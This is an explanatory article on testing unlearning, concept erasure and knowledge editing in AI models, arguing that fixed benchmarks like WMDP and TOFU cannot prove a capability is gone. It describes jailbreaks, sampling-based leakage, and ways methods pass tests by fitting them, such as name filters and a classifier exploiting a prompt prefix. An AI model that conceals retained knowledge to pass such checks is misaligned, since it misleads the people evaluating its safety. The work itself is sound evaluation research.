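# Why fixed test sets cannot show that a model has lost a capability or concept

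## How is removal from a model done and tested?

Unlearning, concept erasure and knowledge editing are ways of changing a trained AI model so that it loses something it learned. Developers use them when a model contains material it should not, such as a private person's details, expert knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, a living painter's style, or an outdated fact. Retraining from scratch without the offending data would be the cleanest remedy, but for a large model that means paying for the whole training run again. So developers modify the existing model and then check the result, usually with a list of questions or prompts written beforehand.

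The removal target is the capability or concept the developer wants to remove from the model. A probe is one question or prompt used to test whether the target is gone, and a static test set is a list of probes that stays the same regardless of the model's answers. Because a finite list can't cover every way of asking about the target, a good score doesn't prove that the target is gone.

### Three kinds of modification

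Unlearning changes a model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some data or topic. In the best-known early case, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) modified a language model to remove its knowledge of the Harry Potter books. Before the change, the model identified Harry Potter as the protagonist of J.K. Rowling's series. Afterwards, it described him as a British actor, writer and director, and named a talking cat and a dragon as his two best friends.

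Developers ordinarily train models to refuse dangerous requests about topics such as virology and hacking, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning gives better protection, because a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks. This argument only works if the knowledge is gone, because if it is merely harder to reach, somebody will eventually reach it. Privacy law is another reason to use unlearning. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), cites Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased.

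Concept erasure changes an image generator so that it no longer produces a given object, style, character or kind of content. If the erasure of Van Gogh's style succeeds, a prompt for a starry night by Van Gogh produces a night sky without that style. The safety argument for erasure is strongest for generators that anyone can download. Users can switch off a separate filter once they have the files, so a developer who wants to prevent sexual or violent images has to change the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model produces.

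Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to replace one stored fact with another. In a standard demonstration, an edited language model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, distinguish editing from unlearning because editing is meant to help people understand and manipulate models, not to protect privacy. But a developer can also use editing to overwrite a private or dangerous fact with a harmless one, and someone then has to establish that the old fact is no longer in the model.

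### How the methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to make text less probable instead of more. The text is the forget data, which here means the training text about the removal target. The procedure has no natural stopping point, and the damage spreads beyond the removal target. Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent and three related methods, and saw models produce gibberish after two passes over the forget data. The usual remedy is to train at the same time on retain data, which is text the model should keep.

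Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a brake on gradient ascent. Its loss, averaged over the questions and answers in the forget data, is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $r$ is the probability that the changing model gives to the answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. At the start the two probabilities are equal, and the push on the weights is the same as in gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less probable than it originally was, the push fades towards nothing. Ren and colleagues cite a proof that the model diverges exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent.

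Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) together with their test set. RMU changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text as it passes from layer to layer. It retrains three layers so that hazardous text produces large activations in a fixed random direction, which the later layers cannot use. A second term in the loss penalizes changes to the activations on harmless text.

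For image generators, Gandikota and colleagues (2023) proposed erased stable diffusion (ESD). A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from noise and removing a little at each step, guided by the prompt. ESD uses a frozen copy of the model to find which way the forbidden phrase steers the picture, then fine-tunes the model to steer the opposite way when the phrase appears. MACE (mass concept erasure), by Lu and colleagues (2024), handles up to a hundred concepts at once. It first rewrites the layers that connect the prompt to the picture, so that the forbidden phrase carries no more information than a general term would. It then trains a small add-on module for each concept to remove what is left, and merges the modules.

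The main methods for single facts are known as locate-then-edit. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) scrambled the subject of a sentence inside the model, then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. The results pointed to a few middle layers. They then computed a small change to the weights of one of these layers so that the subject led to a new fact instead of the original one.

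Ren and colleagues sort these methods by what they are meant to achieve. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge, and RMU as an attempt to suppress it, meaning that the model stops showing the removal target under some inputs but still holds it. What a modified model still holds is its residual knowledge. They add that many methods built for removal may in practice only suppress. Li and colleagues rate RMU more highly, as a substantial alteration that prevents recall, but concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes so few layers. Ren and colleagues think suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, while a legal duty to delete may require removal. It is doubtful that suppression is enough for weapons knowledge, because the people seeking it will try hard to get it.

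### The parts of a standard test

*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, describes the usual test. The tester starts with a base model, sometimes fine-tuning it on extra data so that it clearly holds the removal target. The unlearning method then trains the model on forget data and retain data. Next, the tester asks the modified model forget questions and retain questions and computes a score. A method does well if the model now fails the forget questions but answers the retain questions about as well as before. Papers use "forget set" for both the forget data and the forget questions, which can be the same text or quite different.

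Li and colleagues' trial of RMU has all of these parts. The forget data were biology papers from PubMed and security documents from GitHub, and the retain data came from Wikipedia. The forget questions were the multiple-choice ones in WMDP on biosecurity and cybersecurity. The team tested retention with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, which grades conversation. Guessing scores 25% on the multiple-choice sets.

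| Model, before → after RMU | WMDP biosecurity (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

This passes by the field's standards because all six hazard scores fell to within nine points of random guessing and MMLU dropped by at most two points.

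The score is a substitute for something better, a comparison with a reference model, which is a model trained without the forget data. Ren and colleagues define the whole task that way. If $p^*$ is the distribution of outputs from the reference model, unlearning means finding the reachable distribution $p_u$ that lies closest to it:

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} D(p, p^*)$$

with $D$ some measure of distance. A low score on forget questions is a much weaker condition than a small $D$, which has to hold over everything a user might type.

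Thaker and colleagues call comparison with a retrained model the gold standard, but say it is seldom feasible for large language models because the training data are often unavailable and retraining costs too much. One retrained model may not be enough, because two training runs on the same data differ by chance. The guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, involved more than 500 copies of the model, which Maini and colleagues rule out for language models because of the cost. For a target like weapons knowledge, somebody would also have to find every document that contains the knowledge, in a collection of trillions of words, before retraining could begin.

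### The main test sets

*Who's Harry Potter?* tests removal with 300 questions about the books. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scores each answer from 0 to 5. General-purpose benchmarks unrelated to the novels test what the altered model can still do.

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) avoids the reference-model problem by inventing the information to be removed. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 in all. They fine-tuned language models on the full set and then tried to make them unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The often-quoted figure of 4,000 is the size of the full set, and the part to be forgotten has only 40, 200 or 400 questions. Because the invented authors appear nowhere else, a reference model needs only a short fine-tuning run on the remaining authors, and two graphics cards were enough for all the experiments.

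TOFU's score for forgetting uses the reference model directly. For each forget question $q$, the tester computes a truth ratio,

$$R = \frac{\text{mean over wrong answers } \hat a \text{ of } P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $\tilde a$ is a reworded version of the right answer and the exponents correct for the length of the answers. A low ratio means that the model still favours the truth, even if it no longer says it. A statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference model, and the p-value is the score: high if the two look alike, low if they are easy to tell apart. The measure is sensitive. A model trained on all the authors and a model trained without the 10% to be forgotten gave a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ on the forget questions. None of the four methods that Maini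 and colleagues tried got above 0.05 on the smallest forget set. On the larger ones, the models that scored well on forgetting had become useless for anything else.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) targets real knowledge, but sources disagree about how many questions it contains. The Center for AI Safety gave 4,157 when it announced *The WMDP Benchmark*, and *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still lists that number. The paper by Li and colleagues and its July 2024 conference version give the current figure, 3,668. According to the project's notes, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, the team dropped some cybersecurity questions in April 2024 because they were too long, and some biosecurity questions because they had too little potential for misuse.

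The questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. At least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard, so the writers used a proxy, asking about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. To test this proxy, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biosecurity questions, before and after RMU. This is decent evidence that RMU had not simply tuned the model to the published questions, although the private ones came from the same writing process and were asked in the same format.

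RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) is the largest of the four. Its targets are 200 famous people, and *RWKU* (2024) has 13,131 forget probes: 3,268 sentences with a blank to fill in, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw the knowledge out less directly. Another 11,379 probes test neighbouring knowledge that should survive. *RWKU* filters the probes against widely used open models to make sure that those models held the facts in the first place. It comes closest to covering what a determined questioner might try, but its probes are still fixed in advance.

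Image generators are tested with lists of prompts instead of questions. Schramowski and colleagues published the most common list, I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), in 2023. It contains 4,703 prompts written by real users that tend to produce nudity, violence and similar content. The tester generates an image for each prompt before and after erasure and compares how many images an automatic detector flags. The retention test uses captions of ordinary photographs as prompts.

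To test an edited fact, the tester asks the model for it in the original wording and in paraphrase, and checks that the model's answers about similar facts have not changed. Shah and colleagues note that some newer tests also follow chains of related facts to see whether the model's answers reflect the edit.

### How much rests on these lists

Thaker and colleagues reviewed the 72 papers from 2024 in a public catalogue of language-model unlearning research and found that 82% tested their methods with forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%, and almost half of the papers used one of just five test sets. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the catalogue may reflect its curators' tastes, and the figures cover only one year. Two later papers suggest that the habit has lasted, though they are too few to show how common it is. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025)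 calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning algorithms. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP and MMLU to check the removal of hazardous knowledge from two small 2023 models. It claims an improvement because its method scores lower than RMU on WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU.

The people who built the test sets were more careful than many of their users. The WMDP paper, in a passage that Thaker and colleagues quote, warns that "benchmarking on only WMDP may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Li and colleagues also acknowledge that accuracy on the questions cannot show whether the knowledge has been fully removed from the model. Eldan and Russinovich wrote that their evaluation might be "blind to more adversarial means of extracting information". Maini and colleagues noted that a method might change a model's outputs only for a particular question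 and others close to it, creating a false promise of unlearning. Thaker and colleagues nevertheless found four papers that relied on WMDP alone, and many more that added only one or two other sets. They also criticise the warnings for leaving unclear what a reader can conclude from a good score.

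## Why can a finite test set not prove absence?

A developer who announces that a model has lost a capability or concept makes a claim about every input that anyone could give it. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, state the claim for image generators: the erased model should not produce content representing the concept under any interaction with it. The same statement works for language models. Let $M$ be the modified model, $X$ the set of permitted inputs, $c$ the removal target and $E$ an evaluator (a person or a program) that returns 1 if a response shows any trace of $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. The removal claim is then

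$$E(M(x),\,c)=0\quad\text{for every } x\in X$$

A response is a leak if $E$ returns 1 for it. One leak refutes the claim if the evaluator is right, but a thousand responses without a leak don't prove it, because $X$ contains every question, prompt and conversation that fits in the model's context window, and the tester has tried only a thousand of them.

A finite set of tests cannot by itself prove a general claim, but engineers can trust a bridge after a few load tests because they know how steel behaves between the loads they tried. A few probes would likewise be enough for a model if its knowledge of a subject were either wholly present or wholly absent, so that one answer showing no knowledge meant the others would show none either. Nobody has shown that modified models work like this, and the methods in use give reason to doubt it. With RMU, for example, a tester has to try an unfamiliar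 wording to find out whether it also triggers the scrambled activations.

### How much a perfect score rules out

Suppose a tester draws $n$ queries at random from real use, each independently of the others, and sees no leaks. If the true leak rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound on the leak rate:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

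The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, after a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on medical risks. They stressed that observing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

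For the 300 queries in the Harry Potter test, the upper bound on the leak rate is 1%. A model that leaked more often would very likely have leaked at least once during the test. But a 1% rate still means 10,000 leaks in a million similar queries. The lower bound is zero, a limitation that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes, so the perfect score is equally consistent with a model that never leaks.

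The same arithmetic applies to kinds of query. If one query in 1,000 is of a particular kind, a random set of 300 has a 74% chance ($0.999^{300}$) of containing none of them. The model could then leak on every query of that kind and still get a perfect score. The table gives both figures for tests of the same length as the well-known ones, generously assuming that the probes are random draws and the model passes them all.

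| Probes | Test of that length | Upper bound on leak rate | Leaks per million queries, up to | Chance of missing a one-in-1,000 kind of query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | TOFU, smallest forget set | 7.2% | 72,000 | 96% |
| 300 | *Who's Harry Potter?* | 1.0% | 10,000 | 74% |
| 4,703 | I2P | 0.064% | 640 | 0.9% |
| 13,131 | RWKU, all forget probes | 0.023% | 230 | under 0.001% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a similar calculation to tests for harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, a test with 313 prompts has a 73.1% chance of finding none. Reducing that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, and the largest test set in the review had 2,100. The paper recommends that testers who find no harmful answers also publish the upper bound on the rate. This would require no extra testing, and a reader who sees "up to 1%"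 is less likely to assume the rate is zero.

### Why real test sets fall short of the bound

The rule of three requires independent, random draws from the queries that matter, which unlearning tests don't provide. The probes in a set like WMDP or TOFU come from one writing process and share a format, so a second probe adds less information than the first. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions about only two authors. In the extreme case where all 20 questions about an author leak or stay clean together, 40 clean answers amount to two independent observations, and the upper bound on the leak rate rises from 7% to 78%.

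Adding more questions of the same kind to a test set can't prove that a capability is absent. Ten thousand multiple-choice questions would estimate very precisely how a model answers multiple-choice questions, but they wouldn't show how it responds to a request for an essay. Xue and colleagues make the same criticism of tests for image generators, where fixed prompt sets cover only a few of the strategies someone might use to bring back a removed concept.

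The probes also need to represent the right population of queries. For an ordinary product, a random sample of past customer traffic might satisfy the assumptions behind the bound, but it would not represent well the people who ask about pathogens or try to reconstruct a stranger's address. Customers rarely do either, and the people who do will rephrase, break the question into parts and try again when the first attempt fails.

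### Average-case and worst-case claims

"The model no longer leaks" can mean that it rarely leaks in ordinary use, or that nobody can make it leak. The former is an average-case claim. If $Q$ is the distribution of queries in use and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerated rate, it says

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[E(M(x),c)=1\big]\le\varepsilon$$

The worst-case claim applies the same limit to each permitted input separately:

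$$\max_{x\in X}\;\Pr\big[E(M(x),c)=1\mid x\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here the probability is over the model's own randomness, since most models can give different answers to the same question. With $\varepsilon=0$, the worst-case claim is the same as the removal claim. Random sampling can support an average-case claim, with the bound above, but not a worst-case claim, because one very bad input may be so rare in $Q$ that no sample of a practical size will include it.

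The claim a developer needs depends on what they are trying to remove. A publisher worried about a chatbot that recites novels may accept one recitation in 100,000 conversations. For weapons knowledge or a private address, the average rate is a poor guide to what a determined searcher could get. Once someone finds a wording that works and posts it online, more people use it, and the old average no longer applies even to ordinary use.

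In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can look safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information among billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each query in a sample produces the unwanted behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. They use this to forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the volume tested. This improves on counting failures because it uses near misses, which are lost in a pass-or-fail score. But it extrapolates from the kinds of query in the sample, so a sample of I2P-style prompts or exam questions would only forecast failures on similar queries.

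### One question, many answers

Even for a single fixed question, one clean answer is weak evidence of absence. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question gets the same answer every time. Chatbots usually sample from these probabilities instead, so less probable tokens sometimes appear. If 2% of the sampled answers to a question leak, the chance of at least one leak in 100 samples is $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%, but a greedy test of the same question may never show one.

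*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) gave early evidence that greedy decoding can miss knowledge a model still has. It tested Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model on a separate set of questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. The unlearning appeared successful under greedy decoding, but the model still produced correct answers under sampling. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the leak rate was above 10%. This doesn't mean that 38% of the questions leak more than 10% of the time, because the bound depends on the number of samples as well as the number of leaks (with no leaks in $n$ samples, it is $1-0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence).

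Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leaks build up over repeated attempts. Their score, leak@$k$, is the expected value of the most revealing of $k$ sampled answers:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big]$$

where $S_j$ rates how much answer $j$ reveals, from 0 to 1. In the main TOFU experiment the rating was simply 1 if an automatic classifier judged that the answer implied the correct one, and 0 otherwise, so leak@$k$ is the expected share of questions that leak at least once in $k$ tries. The team sampled 200 answers to each of 400 forget questions from versions of a small Llama model.

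| Model | 1 answer (%) | 16 answers (%) | 128 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on all authors | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Reference, trained without the forget authors | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 24.6 | 58.9 | 76.4 |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| RULE, the team's own method | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The share of questions on which the NPO model leaks rises from a fifth to three quarters. Scholten and colleagues had proposed an entropy penalty to make answers to questions about the material to be forgotten less varied, but it didn't help here.

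The most important row, though, is the reference model, which never saw the forget authors and still "leaks" on 62% of the questions when given 128 tries. Many of the questions are guessable. Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested models on BBC news stories, one of which reported the new number of the 666 bus to Hel, in Poland. A reference model trained without the stories gave the right answer, 669, at least once in 64 attempts. So most of NPO's 74.5% may be luck, and the 12-point gap between NPO and the reference is better evidence of residual knowledge. Even the original model got only 28.8% on a single try, which suggests that it hadn't learned the invented facts firmly.

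This is also where the removal claim and the definition of unlearning that Ren and colleagues use come apart. By the removal claim, RULE's 4.1% is nearly perfect. By the standard of closeness to a reference model, it is further from the target than NPO, because a model that had never heard of the authors would guess right far more often. RULE trains on the same 400 questions and repeatedly adds the model's own leaking answers to the forget data. The result may be a model that steers away from the right answers, which is different from not knowing them. (An appendix lists much higher leak rates under RULE's name, but they match another method's row almost exactly and look like a labelling error.)

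An average leak rate can hide these differences. The NPO model leaked on 19% of the questions under greedy decoding, and 20.5% of its sampled answers leaked. But questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. The BBC questions suggest that a hidden answer can emerge once the model has produced the first part of it. On a question about the price of a driving test, the model gave the correct first digit a probability of only 0.18, but it gave the last digit 0.86 once the earlier digits were in place. These figures are averages over just two leaked answers, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

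A developer who controls the sampling can reduce the problem. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted the sampler to words close to the most probable ones, extra attempts at the TOFU questions added little. This is a reasonable defence when a company serves the model through its own interface, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose how to sample from them.

Counting the worst of many attempts can also mislead on multiple-choice tests. With four options per question, a model that guesses at random picks the right one at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. This is a reason to discount the rise in leak@$k$ that Reisizadeh and colleagues report for RMU on the multiple-choice version of WMDP's biosecurity questions. They also found that leak@$k$ rose for written answers, which is harder to explain by guessing.

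Refusal tests have a milder form of the same weakness. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5% of the time. A majority verdict is a lenient standard for removal, where even one leak in 20 answers may be too many. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge a larger limit on all such work, which is that drawing more answers to the same inputs does not test any other inputs.

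### Coverage of requests and coverage of probes

The tests discussed so far probe for one removal target in different ways. A developer who offers unlearning as a service claims more broadly that the method works for whatever people ask it to remove. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses "coverage" for the range of deletion requests that a method can fulfil. Elsewhere in this subject, the word means how many of the possible ways to reach one removal target a test tries, as a share of the total. A test could have good coverage in one sense and poor coverage in the other, for instance by asking one question about each of 1,000 people whose information was meant to be removed, or 1,000 questions about one person.

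Luo and colleagues first checked whether a tester can recognise a successful deletion. They trained 502 image classifiers on photographs of pets and aircraft, including models retrained without one chosen image. The deletion was certain in those models, so any failure to detect it was an error in the test. The test was a membership inference attack, which uses a model's responses to infer whether an example was in its training data, and it missed many of the deletions.

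The team found some of the deletions by looking further inside the network. The classifier turns each picture into an embedding of 512 numbers, which its last layer uses to choose among 37 breeds. That layer responds to only 36 independent directions in the 512-dimensional space, so a change in any other direction does not affect the prediction. For 7.8% of the targets, the deletion showed up only outside those 36 directions. For example, the test missed the deletion of an English cocker spaniel picture at 36 dimensions but caught it at 256. Adding dimensions did not always help, because at 384 and above the false alarms for that picture exceeded the 5% limit. The test missed the deletion of an American bulldog picture at every number of dimensions.

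In this experiment, the tests failed to detect real deletions, whereas most of the evidence on unlearning concerns tests that fail to detect leftover knowledge. The experiment also concerns single photographs, and a classifier that loses one picture of a spaniel still recognises spaniels, so the 7.8% doesn't estimate how often a removed capability survives. The same limitation still applies to tests for capabilities, because two models can differ internally in ways that a tester who sees only their predictions can't detect.

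The paper then asks how much information a test needs in order to tell $n$ different deletions apart. Suppose the tester summarises each deletion as a list of numbers, the same measurements every time, and has a linear score for each target: a weighted sum of those numbers. The score for a target should be at least $a$ when that target is deleted and stay between $-b$ and $b$ when any other is deleted. Let $\rho=b/a$, and let $r$ be the rank of the summaries, meaning the number of independent directions in which they vary. Luo and colleagues prove that

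$$r\ge\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r\ge c\,\frac{\log n}{\rho^2\log(1/\rho)}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and the second bound holds for $\rho$ between $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/2$. The reason is that the table of all scores, with deletions as rows and targets as columns, has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Such a table can't come from too few independent measurements. With 256 targets and $\rho=0.25$, the first bound requires at least 16. As $n$ grows that bound levels off at 16, while the second keeps rising, though only with the logarithm of $n$.

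So a test built on a small, fixed set of measurements must eventually confuse some deletions with others, even if every deletion is perfect. The theorem doesn't rule out testing, because its bound grows only logarithmically and its proof covers only linear scores on shared measurements. But meeting the bound doesn't guarantee that a test will tell deletions apart. In one experiment with 256 targets, measurements of rank 30 could in principle have kept false responses down to 17% of the true one, but the actual figure was 77.5%. The bound also applies to measurements, not probes, so it doesn't give a number of probes that would prove a concept absent.

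A more practical worry is that a test can miss partial deletion. Suppose the request is to delete records 1 and 2, and the tester checks that the score stays low when records 3 and 4 are deleted instead. A score that responds only to record 1 passes this check, but it will also indicate success when record 2 is still there. In a small example with 16 records, suitable scores existed for all 120 pairs when the comparison deletions shared no records with the request. When the comparisons also included deleting only one of the two requested records, no pair had a suitable score.

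Luo and colleagues also tested unlearning methods on a toy model that generates combinations of colour and shape. Each request named one combination to remove. A request counted as covered if the test detected it at least 90% of the time and raised a false alarm at most 5% of the time for any other deletion. Retraining covered every request. The best approximate method covered 98% of requests with 16 combinations, 29% with 64 and 17% with 256. Coverage fell mostly because the methods damaged combinations that should have stayed. According to the abstract, only retraining covers every request, but five other configurations in the results also did so with 256 combinations. Each needed 800 training updates, as many as retraining, which removes the main reason not to retrain.

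Standard language-model tests cover very few removal requests. There are 19,900 ways to pick two of TOFU's 200 authors for removal, and its smallest forget set covers only one of those pairs.

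## Can a method pass by fitting the test?

The bound of about $3/n$ on the leak rate assumes that the tester draws the questions independently of the model. But TOFU, WMDP and the other popular sets are public, so a developer can read the questions while designing a method. A low score on the forget questions may then mean only that the method detects those questions, while the model keeps all the knowledge it had before.

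In October 2024, Thaker and colleagues tested how much of a problem this is by making small changes to the TOFU and WMDP benchmarks, of a kind that an ordinary user might make with no bad intent. The changed questions were in English, on topic, and free of attack strings. Some of the experiments showed that the model could still give out information it had supposedly lost, and others showed that it failed at things it should have kept.

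### Passing without changing the model

Almost every question-and-answer pair in TOFU contains the full name of its invented author. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches the question and the model's reply for the names of the authors to be forgotten. If it finds one, it replaces the reply with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that." They counted refusals as successes on forget questions and correct answers as successes on retain questions. The filter scored 100% on the forget questions when the task was to forget 1% or 5% of the authors. At 10% it scored 99.7%, missing one pair that contained only the author's last name. It always scored 100% on the retain questions.

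This is purely residual knowledge, since the model behind the filter is the original one. But the filter would not pass under TOFU's own statistic. It sets the probability of any answer containing the name to zero, which leaves the truth ratio undefined. A fixed refusal is also very different from the output of a reference model, which would make up an answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence against scoring TOFU by the share of questions missed or refused than against the test as Maini and colleagues designed it.

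ECO (embedding-corrupted prompts), a method published in June 2024, uses a classifier to recognise forget questions, then distorts their numerical form before the model processes them, so that the model answers badly. Its developers claimed the best results so far on TOFU, WMDP and two other sets. For WMDP, they trained the classifier on test questions instead of the forget data.

The standard test software adds a line before every question that names the subject. For the retain questions, the subject generally includes the word "college", as in "college biology", but for the WMDP questions it doesn't. The classifier had learned to use this difference. It separated the two sets perfectly with the line in place, but its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing, when Thaker and colleagues removed the line. This finding applies to the first version of the ECO paper, which was current at the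 time.

Thaker and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the forget documents, but it recognised the forget questions no better than chance, probably because scraped articles look so different from exam questions. They then trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. With the classifier in front of an untouched model, accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions was 31.7%, almost the same as RMU's 31.2%. (On cybersecurity, RMU lowered accuracy much further, to 28.2% against the classifier's 39.8%.) A biosecurity score near 31% can therefore come from a model with scrambled activations or from an untouched model behind a classifier.

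Two other papers went further and claimed success on the same questions used for training. These questions came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of harmful requests that includes separate test questions the papers could have used instead.

### Is a filter a legitimate answer?

There is still a good case for filters when a company serves a model through its own interface, because the company controls the inputs and outputs. Thaker and colleagues accept that filtering can be a reasonable solution there, and think it may even work better than changing the weights. If the company claims only that its customers can't get the material, the test should cover the model together with its filter. A filter that keeps blocking the material during testing is good evidence for that claim.

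If a company puts a filter $F$ on a model $M$, the tester sees only $F(M(x))$. A clean result is compatible with any $M$, including the original, so it is no evidence about the model. This doesn't affect the company's customers until someone finds a question that gets past the filter, but it matters a great deal if the weights leak or the company publishes them, because anyone who has them can run the model without the filter. Filters also fit badly with a legal right to erasure, because a name filter works only as long as the company keeps a list of the people whose data it promised to erase. A refusal can also reveal to the user that a name is on the list.

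Thaker and colleagues recommend calling this work "censorship" or "alignment" and reserving "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data. Their narrow definition would also exclude most work on weapons knowledge, which targets a topic rather than a list of documents. But it would at least stop a filter and a modified model from appearing in the same results table as if they did the same thing.

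### Two questions in one prompt

Each question in TOFU is about one author, whom the model should either forget or remember. Thaker and colleagues combined these questions in pairs. In one prompt, they asked for the name of an author born in Astana, Kazakhstan, on a given date (to be forgotten) and the name of another born in Accra, Ghana (to be remembered). A reference model made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly.

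The unlearned models treated the prompt as a single unit. A model trained by preference optimization, which teaches it to prefer refusals to the original answers, refused the whole prompt. This refusal is damage, because the model could answer the Accra question when asked it alone. ECO's classifier classified the prompt as a retain question, and the model named both authors correctly, which is residual knowledge. Over the full set of pairs, both methods failed more often by refusing everything. Gradient ascent's answers were about equally good either way, though they were worse to begin with.

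Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a benchmark called BLUR, also known as RUBY. (It is unrelated to the unlearning method BLUR-NPO.) Several of them had worked on the earlier experiments, so BLUR isn't an independent check on that work. They built combined prompts from four test sets, including 400 prompts for TOFU and 200 for Harry Potter. For WMDP, they first rewrote the multiple-choice questions as open-ended questions.

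The score is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the modified model's answer. The table gives this score for the retain question alone and for the same question in a combined prompt. SCRUB is an older method that trains the model to match the original model's outputs on retain data and to diverge from them on forget data.

| Test set | Gradient ascent, alone → combined | NPO, alone → combined | SCRUB, alone → combined |
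|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 0.32 → 0.31 | 0.52 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.28 |
| *Who's Harry Potter?* | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| WMDP | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.33 → 0.10 |
| RWKU | 0.25 → 0.09 | 0.19 → 0.05 | 0.33 → 0.11 |

Gradient ascent's score on paired questions does hold steady in the TOFU row, but in the other rows it falls by more than half, as the other methods' scores do.

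These drops probably overstate the loss caused by unlearning. Hu and colleagues compare each response with the original model's answer to the single question, but they don't report how well the original model matches that answer when it gets the combined prompt. In an example they print, it explains Euler's theorem in quite different terms when the question comes second. Some of the loss would therefore have happened without any unlearning. In the WMDP row, two of the three models, gradient ascent and NPO, were already broken. Hu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is high when the original model finds a text improbable. On retain questions alone, it was above 100 for these two models, against 1.4 for the original model's own answers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are far from perfect for this purpose.

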